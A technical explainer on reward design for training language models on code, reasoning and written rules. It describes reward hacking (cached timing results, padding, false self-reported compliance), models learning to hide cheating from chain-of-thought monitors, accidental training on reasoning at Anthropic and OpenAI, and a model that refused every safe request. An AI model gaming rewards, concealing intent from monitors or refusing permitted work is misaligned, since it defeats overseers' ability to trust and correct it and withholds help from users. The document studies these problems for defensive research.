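To reward speed, the training system runs each correct program and compares its time with that of a reference solution. Clock time varies from run to run, by about 12% in one set of measurements that Kadam reports. GRPO magnifies small differences, including this noise, when nothing else separates the responses.

Suppose four programs pass their tests and are equally fast, but their measured times are 0.95, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.11 seconds. If the reward is the negative of the time, the mean is −1.02 and the standard deviation is only 0.058. The advantages are then +1.21, +0.35, 0 and −1.55. These are about as large as the advantages for passing or failing a test, but they come entirely from timing noise. Counting the instructions that the processor executes avoids most of this problem, since those counts varied by only 0.03%, but it leaves out some real delays, such as time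 spent waiting for memory.

A speed reward also needs test inputs large enough for a faster method to take measurably less time. Sorting ten numbers takes practically the same time with a fast method as with a slow one. Kadam cites a re-run of 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks in which only 6% of the supposedly fast solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary ones on the tests supplied.

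The easiest way to game a speed reward is to save the answer from an earlier run and return it during the timed run. Kadam's review lists cached timing results among the documented cases of gaming. Using new inputs for every timed run would prevent this. Measuring speed in two ways also helps to identify weaker claims of improvement. All 22 efficiency techniques in Kadam's comparison beat a single ordinary response on a benchmark that uses clock time, but only nine improved the score based on instruction counts.

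### Similarity to a reference change

For repairs to existing software, a developer can set the reward to the degree of overlap, from 0 to 1, between the model's change and the one programmers made. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) gives SWE-RL as an example of a method that uses this reward instead of running tests, since running a large repository's tests for every response takes a lot of computation.

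The similarity reward can favour a broken repair over a correct one. If the programmers' change has ten lines and the model reproduces nine of them but reverses the one comparison that matters, it scores about 0.9 for a repair that does not work. A correct repair that fixes the bug differently may score close to zero. In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, a similarity reward raised one model's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 68.9% but lowered its score on the harder LiveCodeBench from 13.4% to 7.1%. The survey recommends tests as the primary reward for such repairs wherever tests exist, with similarity at most as an auxiliary reward.

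### Several signals in one reward

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues combined several of these signals in a weighted sum with fixed weights. They trained one version for ordinary Python and another for programs that control a service robot.

| Component | What it measures | Weight, Python | Weight, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Tokens that break the rules of the language | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linter (Ruff) | Syntax errors, common logical mistakes, possible vulnerabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 |
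| Data flow | Match with a reference in how values pass between variables | 0.1 | not used |
| Unit tests | Whether the program gives the right results | 0.7 | not used |
| Simulator | Whether the robot could carry the program out | not used | 0.8 |

A separate penalty for drifting away from the original model had a coefficient of 0.1 for Python and 0.9 for the robot.

The Python reward gives the most weight to correctness, as measured by tests. If every component ran from 0 to 1, a correct program would score at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, whatever their marks on the other components.

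The method is unusual in how it assigns reward to individual tokens. A standard PPO implementation gives the whole score at the last token of the response, and the value network has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed. In this method, the syntax check flags a bad token as the model writes it. If Ruff reports an unused import on the first line, only the tokens on that line are penalised for it.

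Both versions started from Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters and used about 5,000 training examples. On MBPP+, which adds harder tests to the basic Python exercises, the share of problems solved rose from 41.3% to 55.6%. On 80 robot tasks, the original model's programs stopped with a Python error 77 times and never succeeded. After training, 11 programs stopped with a Python error and 14 succeeded. That is a large change for a small model, though the 7-billion-parameter version solved 30 of the tasks without this training.

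None of this shows that the linter reward helped, since the researchers ran no ablations (repeat training runs with one component removed). They also did not report linter findings or vulnerabilities before and after training, although the reward was meant to improve style and security. An ablation without the linter reward, scored by a different analyser and a few human readers, would have shown whether the reward improved this model's code.

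Kadam ran an experiment closer to that test. He used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models, rewarding code that passed its tests with no analyser findings, then compared them with best-of-n applied to the untrained models. Trained and untrained models each wrote four programs per task, and the same script chose among them.

| Measure | Trained models compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 6.3 and 6.7 fewer |
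| Programs with a security finding | 8 and 9 percentage points fewer |
| Cognitive complexity | no clear difference |
| Tests for working and secure code | no clear difference |
| Human rating, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.07 higher, margin of error 0.26 |

Training clearly helped only in the first two rows, which come from analysers like those in the reward. A grader also scored one of the two trained models slightly higher. The issue count was a good measure to start with. Across a sample of 440 programs, those with more issues got markedly lower human ratings. But once training had lowered the count, the difference it made to readers was too small to detect. The raters were Kadam and a colleague at his company, so a larger outside panel might find an effect that they missed. Still, best-of-n with the same analysers is worth trying before such a reward, because it needs no training.

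### Graders and their biases

Many things that maintainers care about, such as whether a change duplicates an existing function, can't be tested mechanically. A grader can score them against a rubric, and the training system combines the scores into a weighted total. A language model can write a usable draft of the rubric. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), no draft needed a complete rewrite, but developers corrected errors or made-up details in nine of them and made other edits so that the rubrics would accept other kinds of valid repairs.

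The easiest way to get a high score from a grader model is to look thorough. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 grader models with those of human developers. Even the best graders agreed with people only 6–18% more often than chance. In conversations about code, the graders favoured longer explanations where people favoured shorter ones. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced the variable names in programs with random strings, which would make the code harder for a person to follow. Graders scored the altered programs higher than the originals when the strings had two or more characters, and longer strings raised the scores further, whether or not the code was correct.

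A grader in Kadam's study did better. With a correction for length and a rubric that described each mark, it agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Mittal and colleagues set a harder task, predicting what people prefer in realistic work with partial context, which probably explains part of the difference. Training also involves this harder task, because the grader has to rank several similar attempts at one request. A good correlation on ordinary code is also weak evidence that a grader will accurately judge code from a model trained for thousands of steps to raise that grader's scores.

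In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on such scores. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using different sources of reward, and then checked the code with unit tests. The sources included GPT-5 as a grader and SkyLlama, a reward model with top results on a standard benchmark for reward models.

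| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1, LeetCode | Llama 3.1, MBPP | Qwen3, LeetCode | Qwen3, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.2% | 41.2% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5 grader | 7.2% | 45.2% | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| SkyLlama reward model | 9.0% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 14.9% |

The GPT-5 grader improved three of the four results, and the fourth fell by nine problems on a test set of 223. SkyLlama's rewards severely damaged the Llama model's performance on MBPP, so a high rank on a benchmark for reward models doesn't guarantee that a reward model will improve the model it trains. Under the GPT-5 grader, average response length across all tasks also grew, by 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. Correct programs and higher grades can therefore come with padding, which matters to developers who want concise code.

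Graders can also assess the steps a model takes. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) used a grader to choose among a coding agent's possible next steps. The grader had access to the official repair and gave equal weight to following a recommended workflow, gaining useful information, planning from earlier findings and avoiding errors. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the tests and trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate 500 of them. That model solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained on runs selected by test results alone. Because every run had to pass the tests, a mistake by the grader could at worst promote an odd route to a working repair.

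### What to reward, what to require and what to leave to people

Maintainers already separate "blocker" criteria from the rest of their standards. The FrontierCode benchmark scores each submission on a weighted rubric but gives zero to any that fails a blocker, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A training reward can copy this with a gate, a rule that gives one reward only if another condition holds.

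The gate should include tests, a successful build and any security tests that exist. It should also include the few linter and scanner rules that a project would never waive, such as a ban on running user input as code. The list should stay short enough for some responses to pass. Layout doesn't need a reward, since an automatic formatter can fix it after the model has finished.

It is reasonable to reward speed among programs that have passed the gate, provided the developer measures it by counting instructions, uses large inputs and ignores differences too small to matter. Code can also earn a modest reward for meeting specific rubric criteria. "Uses the project's existing date parser" leaves a grader less room for error than "is well designed", and hiding the model's explanation from the grader removes one easy way to inflate the grade. The remaining linter warnings deserve little or no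 weight, because Kadam's readers barely noticed when they disappeared.

Human reviewers still have to judge whether a design suits the project, whether the next programmer will understand the names and whether a scanner's warning matters in context. They can't score every response in training, but they can rate a sample at intervals without knowing which version of the model wrote it. If the number of warnings keeps falling but the reviewers' ratings don't improve, the developer should take the linter out of the reward.

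## Rewarding reasoning: answers, steps and length

The depth of a model's reasoning cannot be measured directly, whereas linters and timers measure at least part of code quality. Developers who want deeper reasoning therefore reward a substitute, which may be the correctness of the final answer, the quality of the individual steps, or the amount of text the model writes before it answers. Any of these can increase without the reasoning getting better.

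### Right answers by wrong reasoning

An outcome reward gives one score to a complete response, usually for its final answer. It doesn't score the method, so the model is free to find its own, but it also rewards invalid methods that reach the right answer. For example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might correctly divide both numbers by 16, or it might wrongly cross out the two sixes. Both responses get 1/4 and earn a score of 1, so the update makes both methods more likely.

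Crossing out digits fails on almost all other fractions, so a varied set of problems would soon discourage it. More generally, training favours sound reasoning if it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose half the responses to a problem reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half contain a flaw and are right 30% of the time. The overall pass rate is 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.49. In a large group, sound responses get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.61, and flawed ones get −0.61. This difference disappears if flawed reasoning succeeds just as often, for example because the answer is one of two options or follows a pattern in the training problems.

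Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) offer evidence in favour of outcome rewards for mathematics. Critics argue that training with these rewards only makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it already had, because some trained models solve more problems than the original model in a single attempt but no more when both get many attempts. Wen and colleagues reply that a model with many attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better even with many attempts. However, a language model judged the reasoning and could have missed errors.

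A model can also reach a correct outcome without stating the real basis for it in its reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on loan applications and rewarded a simple bias, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning.

Outcome rewards are also coarse. If a 40-step solution has a mistake in its last step, it earns 0, and GRPO makes all 40 steps less likely.

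### Scores for individual steps

A process reward scores each step given the problem and the steps before it. The developer first has to decide what counts as a step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that merge neighbouring steps, split the text according to the model's confidence, or score every token.

The scores usually come from a reward model trained on examples of good and bad steps. People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to mathematical problems, but this is slow and requires annotators who can follow the mathematics.

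A cheaper method estimates a step's value by having a model finish the solution from that step many times and measuring the share of correct answers. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed after step three (a value of 0.75) but only 2 of 16 succeed after step four (0.125), step four probably contains a mistake. A method called OmegaPRM finds the first error by testing the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For 16 steps, this takes about four tests instead of 16.

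Such a label predicts whether the model will succeed, not whether the step is correct. A true statement that doesn't help the model reach the answer gets a low value, and a false one can get a high value if the model usually notices the mistake and repairs it. Some reward models therefore predict success and correctness separately. A developer can also have a grader explain what is wrong with each step before scoring it. This makes scoring errors easier to find, but each score takes more computation.

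### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

The obvious way to combine several step scores into one reward is to add them. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a wrong one has three that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Now suppose the model pads each solution with five harmless sentences, such as restatements of the problem, that score 0.95 each.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
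|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Correct, padded | 7.35 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, three steps | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, padded | 6.75 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

With the sum, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as much as the short correct one. With the average, padding still raises the wrong solution's score almost to that of the short correct one. Padding doesn't change the minimum, which depends only on the weakest step.

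In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in training. When they credited each reasoning step with the total of the scores that followed, training collapsed almost immediately. When they used the lowest of those scores instead, the model needed 30% as many training steps to reach results comparable to those from answer checks. Their best model also received answer checks on a small share of problems.

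If the reward is the lowest step score, one mistaken low score gives a good solution a low reward. This also encourages the model to avoid steps that might score badly, for example by leaving out the difficult part of an argument or hiding it in a vague sentence that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues add that reward models for steps commonly have a length bias, which further encourages padding.

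Their survey finds step scores more useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training, where plain outcome rewards sometimes do better and severe reward hacking is a known problem. A plausible reason is that a reward model's mistake affects only one choice when it picks the best of 16 solutions, but thousands of training updates steer the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. For problems with checkable answers, the main reward should therefore still be for a correct answer, with step scores a small addition at most.

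### Rewards for proofs

The steps of a proof are the result, so there is no separate final answer to compare. If the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and the reward is 1 if the whole proof passes. This avoids rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The reward code must still reject incomplete proofs, because Lean allows the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing argument and produces only a warning. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a translation error can make the theorem trivial, and a valid proof of it would then not solve the original problem.

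Rewarding a model for proofs written in ordinary language requires a grader. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. A grader trained only to match expert scores could give the right score but list faults that didn't exist, so DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real.

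The model that wrote the proofs also assessed them, and part of its reward depended on how accurate those assessments were. It received a higher reward for identifying a gap in a proof than for falsely declaring the proof complete. With a large amount of computation per problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. This is strong evidence that a carefully trained grader can support training on proofs, although competition problems are easier to grade than research mathematics, where experts can miss an error for years.

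### Limits, targets and bonuses for length

Length is the easiest of the substitutes to measure. Developers limit it because long reasoning costs money and time, and because training has to stop a response somewhere. Let L be the length in tokens, L_max the limit, and c the reward for the answer, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A hard limit is

R = c if L ≤ L_max, and R = 0 if L > L_max

A graded penalty starts earlier, in a buffer of B tokens below the limit:

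R = c − p, where

- p = 0 if L ≤ L_max − B
- p = (L − L_max + B) / B if L_max − B < L ≤ L_max
- p = 1 if L > L_max

With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, the two rules give these rewards:

| Response | Hard limit | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cut off at 10,000 tokens without an answer | 0 | −1 |

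The hard limit does not penalise a response until it is cut off. A response cut off one line before the right answer then gets the same 0 as nonsense, and the update discourages all the sound reasoning in it. *DAPO*, the method that discards groups with equal scores, first left cut-off responses out of the update, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. It later added a graded penalty like the one above, with a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%.

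A target budget penalises a response for being too long or too short. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length T in the prompt and used the reward

R = c − α × |L − T|

with α = 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. Missing it by 4,000 costs 1.2, which leaves a correct response with −0.2, less than a wrong response of exactly the right length. The weight α therefore determines how far the model will sacrifice correctness to meet the budget, a trade-off that returns when rewards are combined.

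Other developers reward longer reasoning, usually on problems that the model gets wrong. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded short correct responses more than long correct ones, but penalised long wrong responses less than short wrong ones, to encourage more thought where the model was failing. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard problems by repeating itself, so the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition.

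Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, started from the opposite problem. They trained small models on questions about images, and the responses grew steadily shorter, often at the expense of correctness. Their remedy compares each wrong response with the shortest correct one in its group:

penalty = the shortfall in length, up to a fixed maximum

Suppose the shortest correct response has 300 tokens, and two wrong ones have 120 and 280. The wrong responses fall short by 180 and 20 tokens, so their penalties, measured in thousands of tokens, are 0.18 and 0.02. Correct responses sensibly get no penalty, however short they are. The penalty kept length stable during training. But the 120-token response could also escape the penalty by adding 180 tokens of padding, so stable length alone doesn't show that the model's reasoning became more careful.

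### Whether longer reasoning is better reasoning

Models benefit from reasoning before they answer. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model performs better on software tasks when it can use more computation per task. A chain of thought also lets it solve mathematical problems that take people much longer than those it can solve without one.

The same report has evidence that the content of the reasoning matters far more than its length. Anthropic replaced the reasoning with unrelated filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated. It believes this filler helps Mythos Preview only to a limited extent, because the extra tokens allow some parallel computation but no chain of steps that build on each other. A reward based only on length would give filler the same score as reasoning of equal length.

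In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared several attempts at the same question and found that the shortest was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Part of this gap is surely because a model that has gone wrong keeps writing, so cutting a failing attempt short would not correct it. However, when the researchers trained a model on short, long or randomly chosen solutions, the short ones gave the best results.

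Longer reasoning can even cause mistakes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one kind of task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question included an irrelevant probability about the variety of fruit. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted them but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. The researchers chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't contradict the gains on difficult software and mathematics problems, but they do rule out treating length as a general measure of quality.

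Responses can also grow during training because the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, which discourages long wrong responses less per token than short ones. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a 1,000-token response, but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token response. Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, also drops the division by length. A developer who sees responses lengthen should check for this effect before concluding that the model has learned to reason more thoroughly.

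The evidence supports setting a generous length limit, with a penalty that increases gradually near it, and letting the model determine the length of its responses within that limit. A bonus for length itself would be hard to justify.

### The dispute over scoring the chain of thought

A process reward already scores the chain of thought, as did the reward DeepSeek gave R1 for keeping to one language. The objection to such scores arises because developers also read the chain of thought, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating.

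In 2025 OpenAI gave a reasoning model partly finished code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. Another language model monitored its chain of thought, actions and outputs, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training the reasoning model found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment, and the team noticed both.

The researchers then tried penalising the thoughts that the monitor flagged. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes their conclusion that this "may boost performance in the short run" but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised against strongly optimising the chains of thought of frontier models.

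A group of four responses shows how this can happen. Two are honest attempts that fail the tests and earn 0. The third cheats and writes in its reasoning that it will, so it earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 for that reasoning, for a total of 0. The fourth cheats without mentioning it and earns 1. The advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. If one of the honest attempts had passed, training would have favoured it as much as the fourth response, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

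Scoring whether one line of algebra follows from the last can improve reasoning at a tolerable risk, because the score has little to do with the model's intentions. A grader that gives an entire chain of thought an overall mark will probably mark down an admission of cheating, even if its instructions concern only the quality of the work. Rewarding the model with that mark damages the evidence that a developer would need to detect cheating.

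Models may learn to leave things out of their chain of thought even when the scorer never sees it. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) penalised models for mentioning in their output that they had cheated. They report that the models then also omitted the cheating from their reasoning, even where it was relevant to the task. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output. The safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the experiment used a single task and a cheat that needed little or no reasoning, so it may be harder for a model to leave out a plan that it has to work through in writing.

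Even a standard safeguard may have this effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit a coding environment. The model penalised for drifting from its reference copy cheated while its reasoning suggested otherwise, whereas the model without the penalty cheated openly. The penalty also applies to the reasoning text, so it may have kept the reasoning close to what an honest model would write, but two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference.

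Readable reasoning is still valuable for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that researchers fear this monitorability will not survive changes in training. In separate tests, OpenAI found that models had trouble controlling their chains of thought when told to, which suggested that they would also have trouble hiding things there. Larger models had somewhat more control, while further training and longer thinking reduced it. These results don't guarantee that newer models will be as easy to monitor, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

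Some researchers now train for readability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats it as an objective for the later stages of training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a large Qwen model judges the reasoning, and then evaluates the result with three other models as monitors. Using different monitors is a good precaution, because a model that had only learned to score well with its training judge would probably do less well with them. The older worry remains that a chain of thought can be easy to read and still omit what matters.

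### When rewards saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company works hard to avoid training on chains of thought, out of concern that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless trained on them repeatedly. Its April 2026 risk report disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's responses (which Anthropic calls episodes) during reinforcement learning. These responses came from computer use through graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

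Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader doesn't always change the reward. Code that checks the final contents of a spreadsheet gives the same score regardless of the reasoning. In some cases, though, the reasoning was part of a preference model's input and could easily have affected its score.

Anthropic traced the leaks to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments in April while it rebuilt the system. In August it published new estimates, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

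| Model | Share of responses trained on with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is below the 8% reported in April, but thezvi treats all these figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had thought almost all the leaks were gone and then found more.

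The evidence of harm has become stronger since the first disclosure. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had affected the model. It had found that Mythos Preview solved mathematical problems just as well when its reasoning was paraphrased, so the wording carried no hidden code in that domain, but this test can't detect whether the reasoning leaves something out. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the August document showed that Mythos Preview, the model with the most leakage, was noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. Differences in ability between the models could explain part of that result, and Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general.

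After the April disclosure, Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It counted this as at least the second independent accident of its kind. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's chains of thought had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

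Redwood's main complaint is that the larger error would have been easy to find. It suggests that someone could have read the exact input to the reward code for 100 random responses. If 8% were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood estimates that noticing the fault would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits that these are an outsider's guesses. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier, much rarer error. For such cases, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

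Redwood also credits Anthropic with reporting the accidents openly and notes that the company's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning. It is concerned about the development process, because if a developer can't reliably keep one kind of text out of its rewards, its other assurances about training deserve less trust.

OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw chains of thought during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in 1.5% of responses. OpenAI found the fault after building a system to scan for it. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed roughly constant over the affected training.

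Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the accident had caused him. His remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected responses, and the grader marked down only those. The average scores would barely change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's reinforcement learning involves so many responses that even this fraction might amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject used.

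Redwood also warns against focusing only on such accidents. Penalties on outputs can change the reasoning, as they did in the experiment by lukemarks and colleagues, and a new model trained on an older model's text may leave out the same things. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than the small share of responses that OpenAI graded by mistake.

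## Rewarding compliance with written rules

Companies write rules for how their models should behave. Some are narrow, such as a cap on refunds, and some are broad, such as a ban on helping with crime. Most have no test suite or known answer to check a response against, so the developer has to build the reward from the text of the rules.

### From a rule to a score

To reward compliance with a written rule, the developer divides the rule into statements that are true or false of a response, decides what kind of response each type of request should get, has a grader judge each statement, and combines the judgements into one number.

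Suppose a bank gives its chat assistant this rule: "Do not recommend particular investments. If a customer asks for a recommendation, say briefly that you can't give one, don't criticise the customer, and offer general information instead." For customers who ask for a recommendation, the rule divides into four statements:

- The response recommends no particular investment.
- It says that the assistant can't recommend one.
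- It doesn't criticise the customer.
- It offers general information.

The simplest reward is the share of statements that a response satisfies, like the fraction-passed reward for code. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses this reward, with a grader instead of tests.

A customer asks which of three funds to choose for a pension, and the model writes four responses. The last column counts the ban on recommendations three times.

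| Response | Fails on | Equal weights | Ban counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, then explains how fees and risk differ | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Declines and stops | general information | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Declines, calls the customer careless and stops | criticism, general information | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "I can't recommend one, but people like you do best with Fund B", then explains the fees | recommending a fund | 0.75 | 0.50 |

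The response that breaks the main point of the rule earns the least under the triple weight. With equal weights, it would earn as much as the curt refusal and more than the rude one.

The same response can score well for one request and badly for another. If the customer asks what an index fund is, the assistant should answer, and saying that it can't help should be penalised. The training system therefore has to classify each request before scoring the response, and a wrong classification rewards the wrong behaviour.

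The developer also has to choose a grader. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this. It had five candidate models judge 40 responses and compared their verdicts with the majority verdicts of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that all three share. A few hundred responses labelled by people who know the rules would be a better test.

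### Rules that a program can check

A short script can replace the grader for some rules, such as requirements that a response be valid JSON, stay under 200 words or contain no capital letters. *Tulu 3* used instructions of this kind in its verifiable rewards.

A program can also check rules about tools and procedures if the environment logs every action. Suppose a shop's agent must look up an order before refunding it, and needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above £200. The program can search the log for a lookup of the same order before the refund, read the amount, and check for an approval if the amount is above £200. An agent that never refunds anyone would break neither rule, so the training tasks must include customers who are owed money, and the reward must require that they get it. A grader still has to judge whether the agent explained its decision politely.

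Where a program can check a rule, it is a better choice than a grader, which may accept a response's claims about itself. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared models trained on different rubric rewards, using instructions that a program can check. A model trained with a reward called Rubric-ARM ended 133 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings claimed that the response complied with the instructions. Before this training, the model produced 10 such endings and one such claim. Yet the trained model failed 63% of the capitalisation rules.

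The text the model added to its answers seems to have caused many of the failures. For example, an answer in lower case fails if the model adds a heading with a capital letter. The model's accuracy on one of the two test sets rose by 12 percentage points when the evaluators also accepted responses that passed without their first line, last line or markdown emphasis. The size of this effect varied between rubric rewards. A model trained with another one, Rubric-RM, explicitly claimed compliance only once, though it still failed 34% of the capitalisation rules.

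### Rule-Based Rewards

Much of the later work on rules that need judgement builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace most of the human feedback in safety training, because people had trouble turning detailed rules into consistent rankings. For example, when comparing responses to users at risk of self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries.

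In a more serious failure, the first model the team trained on human rankings refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had seldom ranked refusals of safe requests as bad, so the reward model scored them almost the same as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team added examples of bad refusals and used the corrected model as its baseline.

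Rule-Based Rewards start from two documents. A content policy defines the types of request, in this case within erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy assigns one of three responses to each type:

- A hard refusal contains a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal also declines, but with more care, for example by acknowledging the distress of someone who asks about methods of self-harm.
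- Compliance means a full answer, including for requests that only look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

Mu and colleagues then wrote propositions, statements like those in the bank example: the response apologises, refuses, is judgemental, continues illogically, or complies with at least part of the request. They gave a grader model the conversation and each proposition, and it output yes or no. The reward used the grader's probability of "yes", so a doubtful case counted for less than a clear one. To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand. Average accuracy on those responses was 44% for the smallest grader model and 94% for the largest.

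The total reward adds these judgements to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature, usually the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response. Some combined several propositions into a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed".

A small fitting procedure sets the weights. For each prompt, a language model writes four responses whose correct order follows from the policy. If the model should refuse, these are one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals, and one response with the forbidden content. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over all pairs:

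loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response))

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the other's. If the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer 2.0 and a perfect refusal 0.5, the rule part of the reward must favour the refusal by at least 2.5 to bring the loss to zero. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

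In the main test, members of the team judged responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, a and b, calculated as 2ab/(a + b). It stays close to the lower percentage when the two are far apart. A model that refused everything would score 100% on safety and 0% on avoiding needless refusals, so its F1 would be 0.

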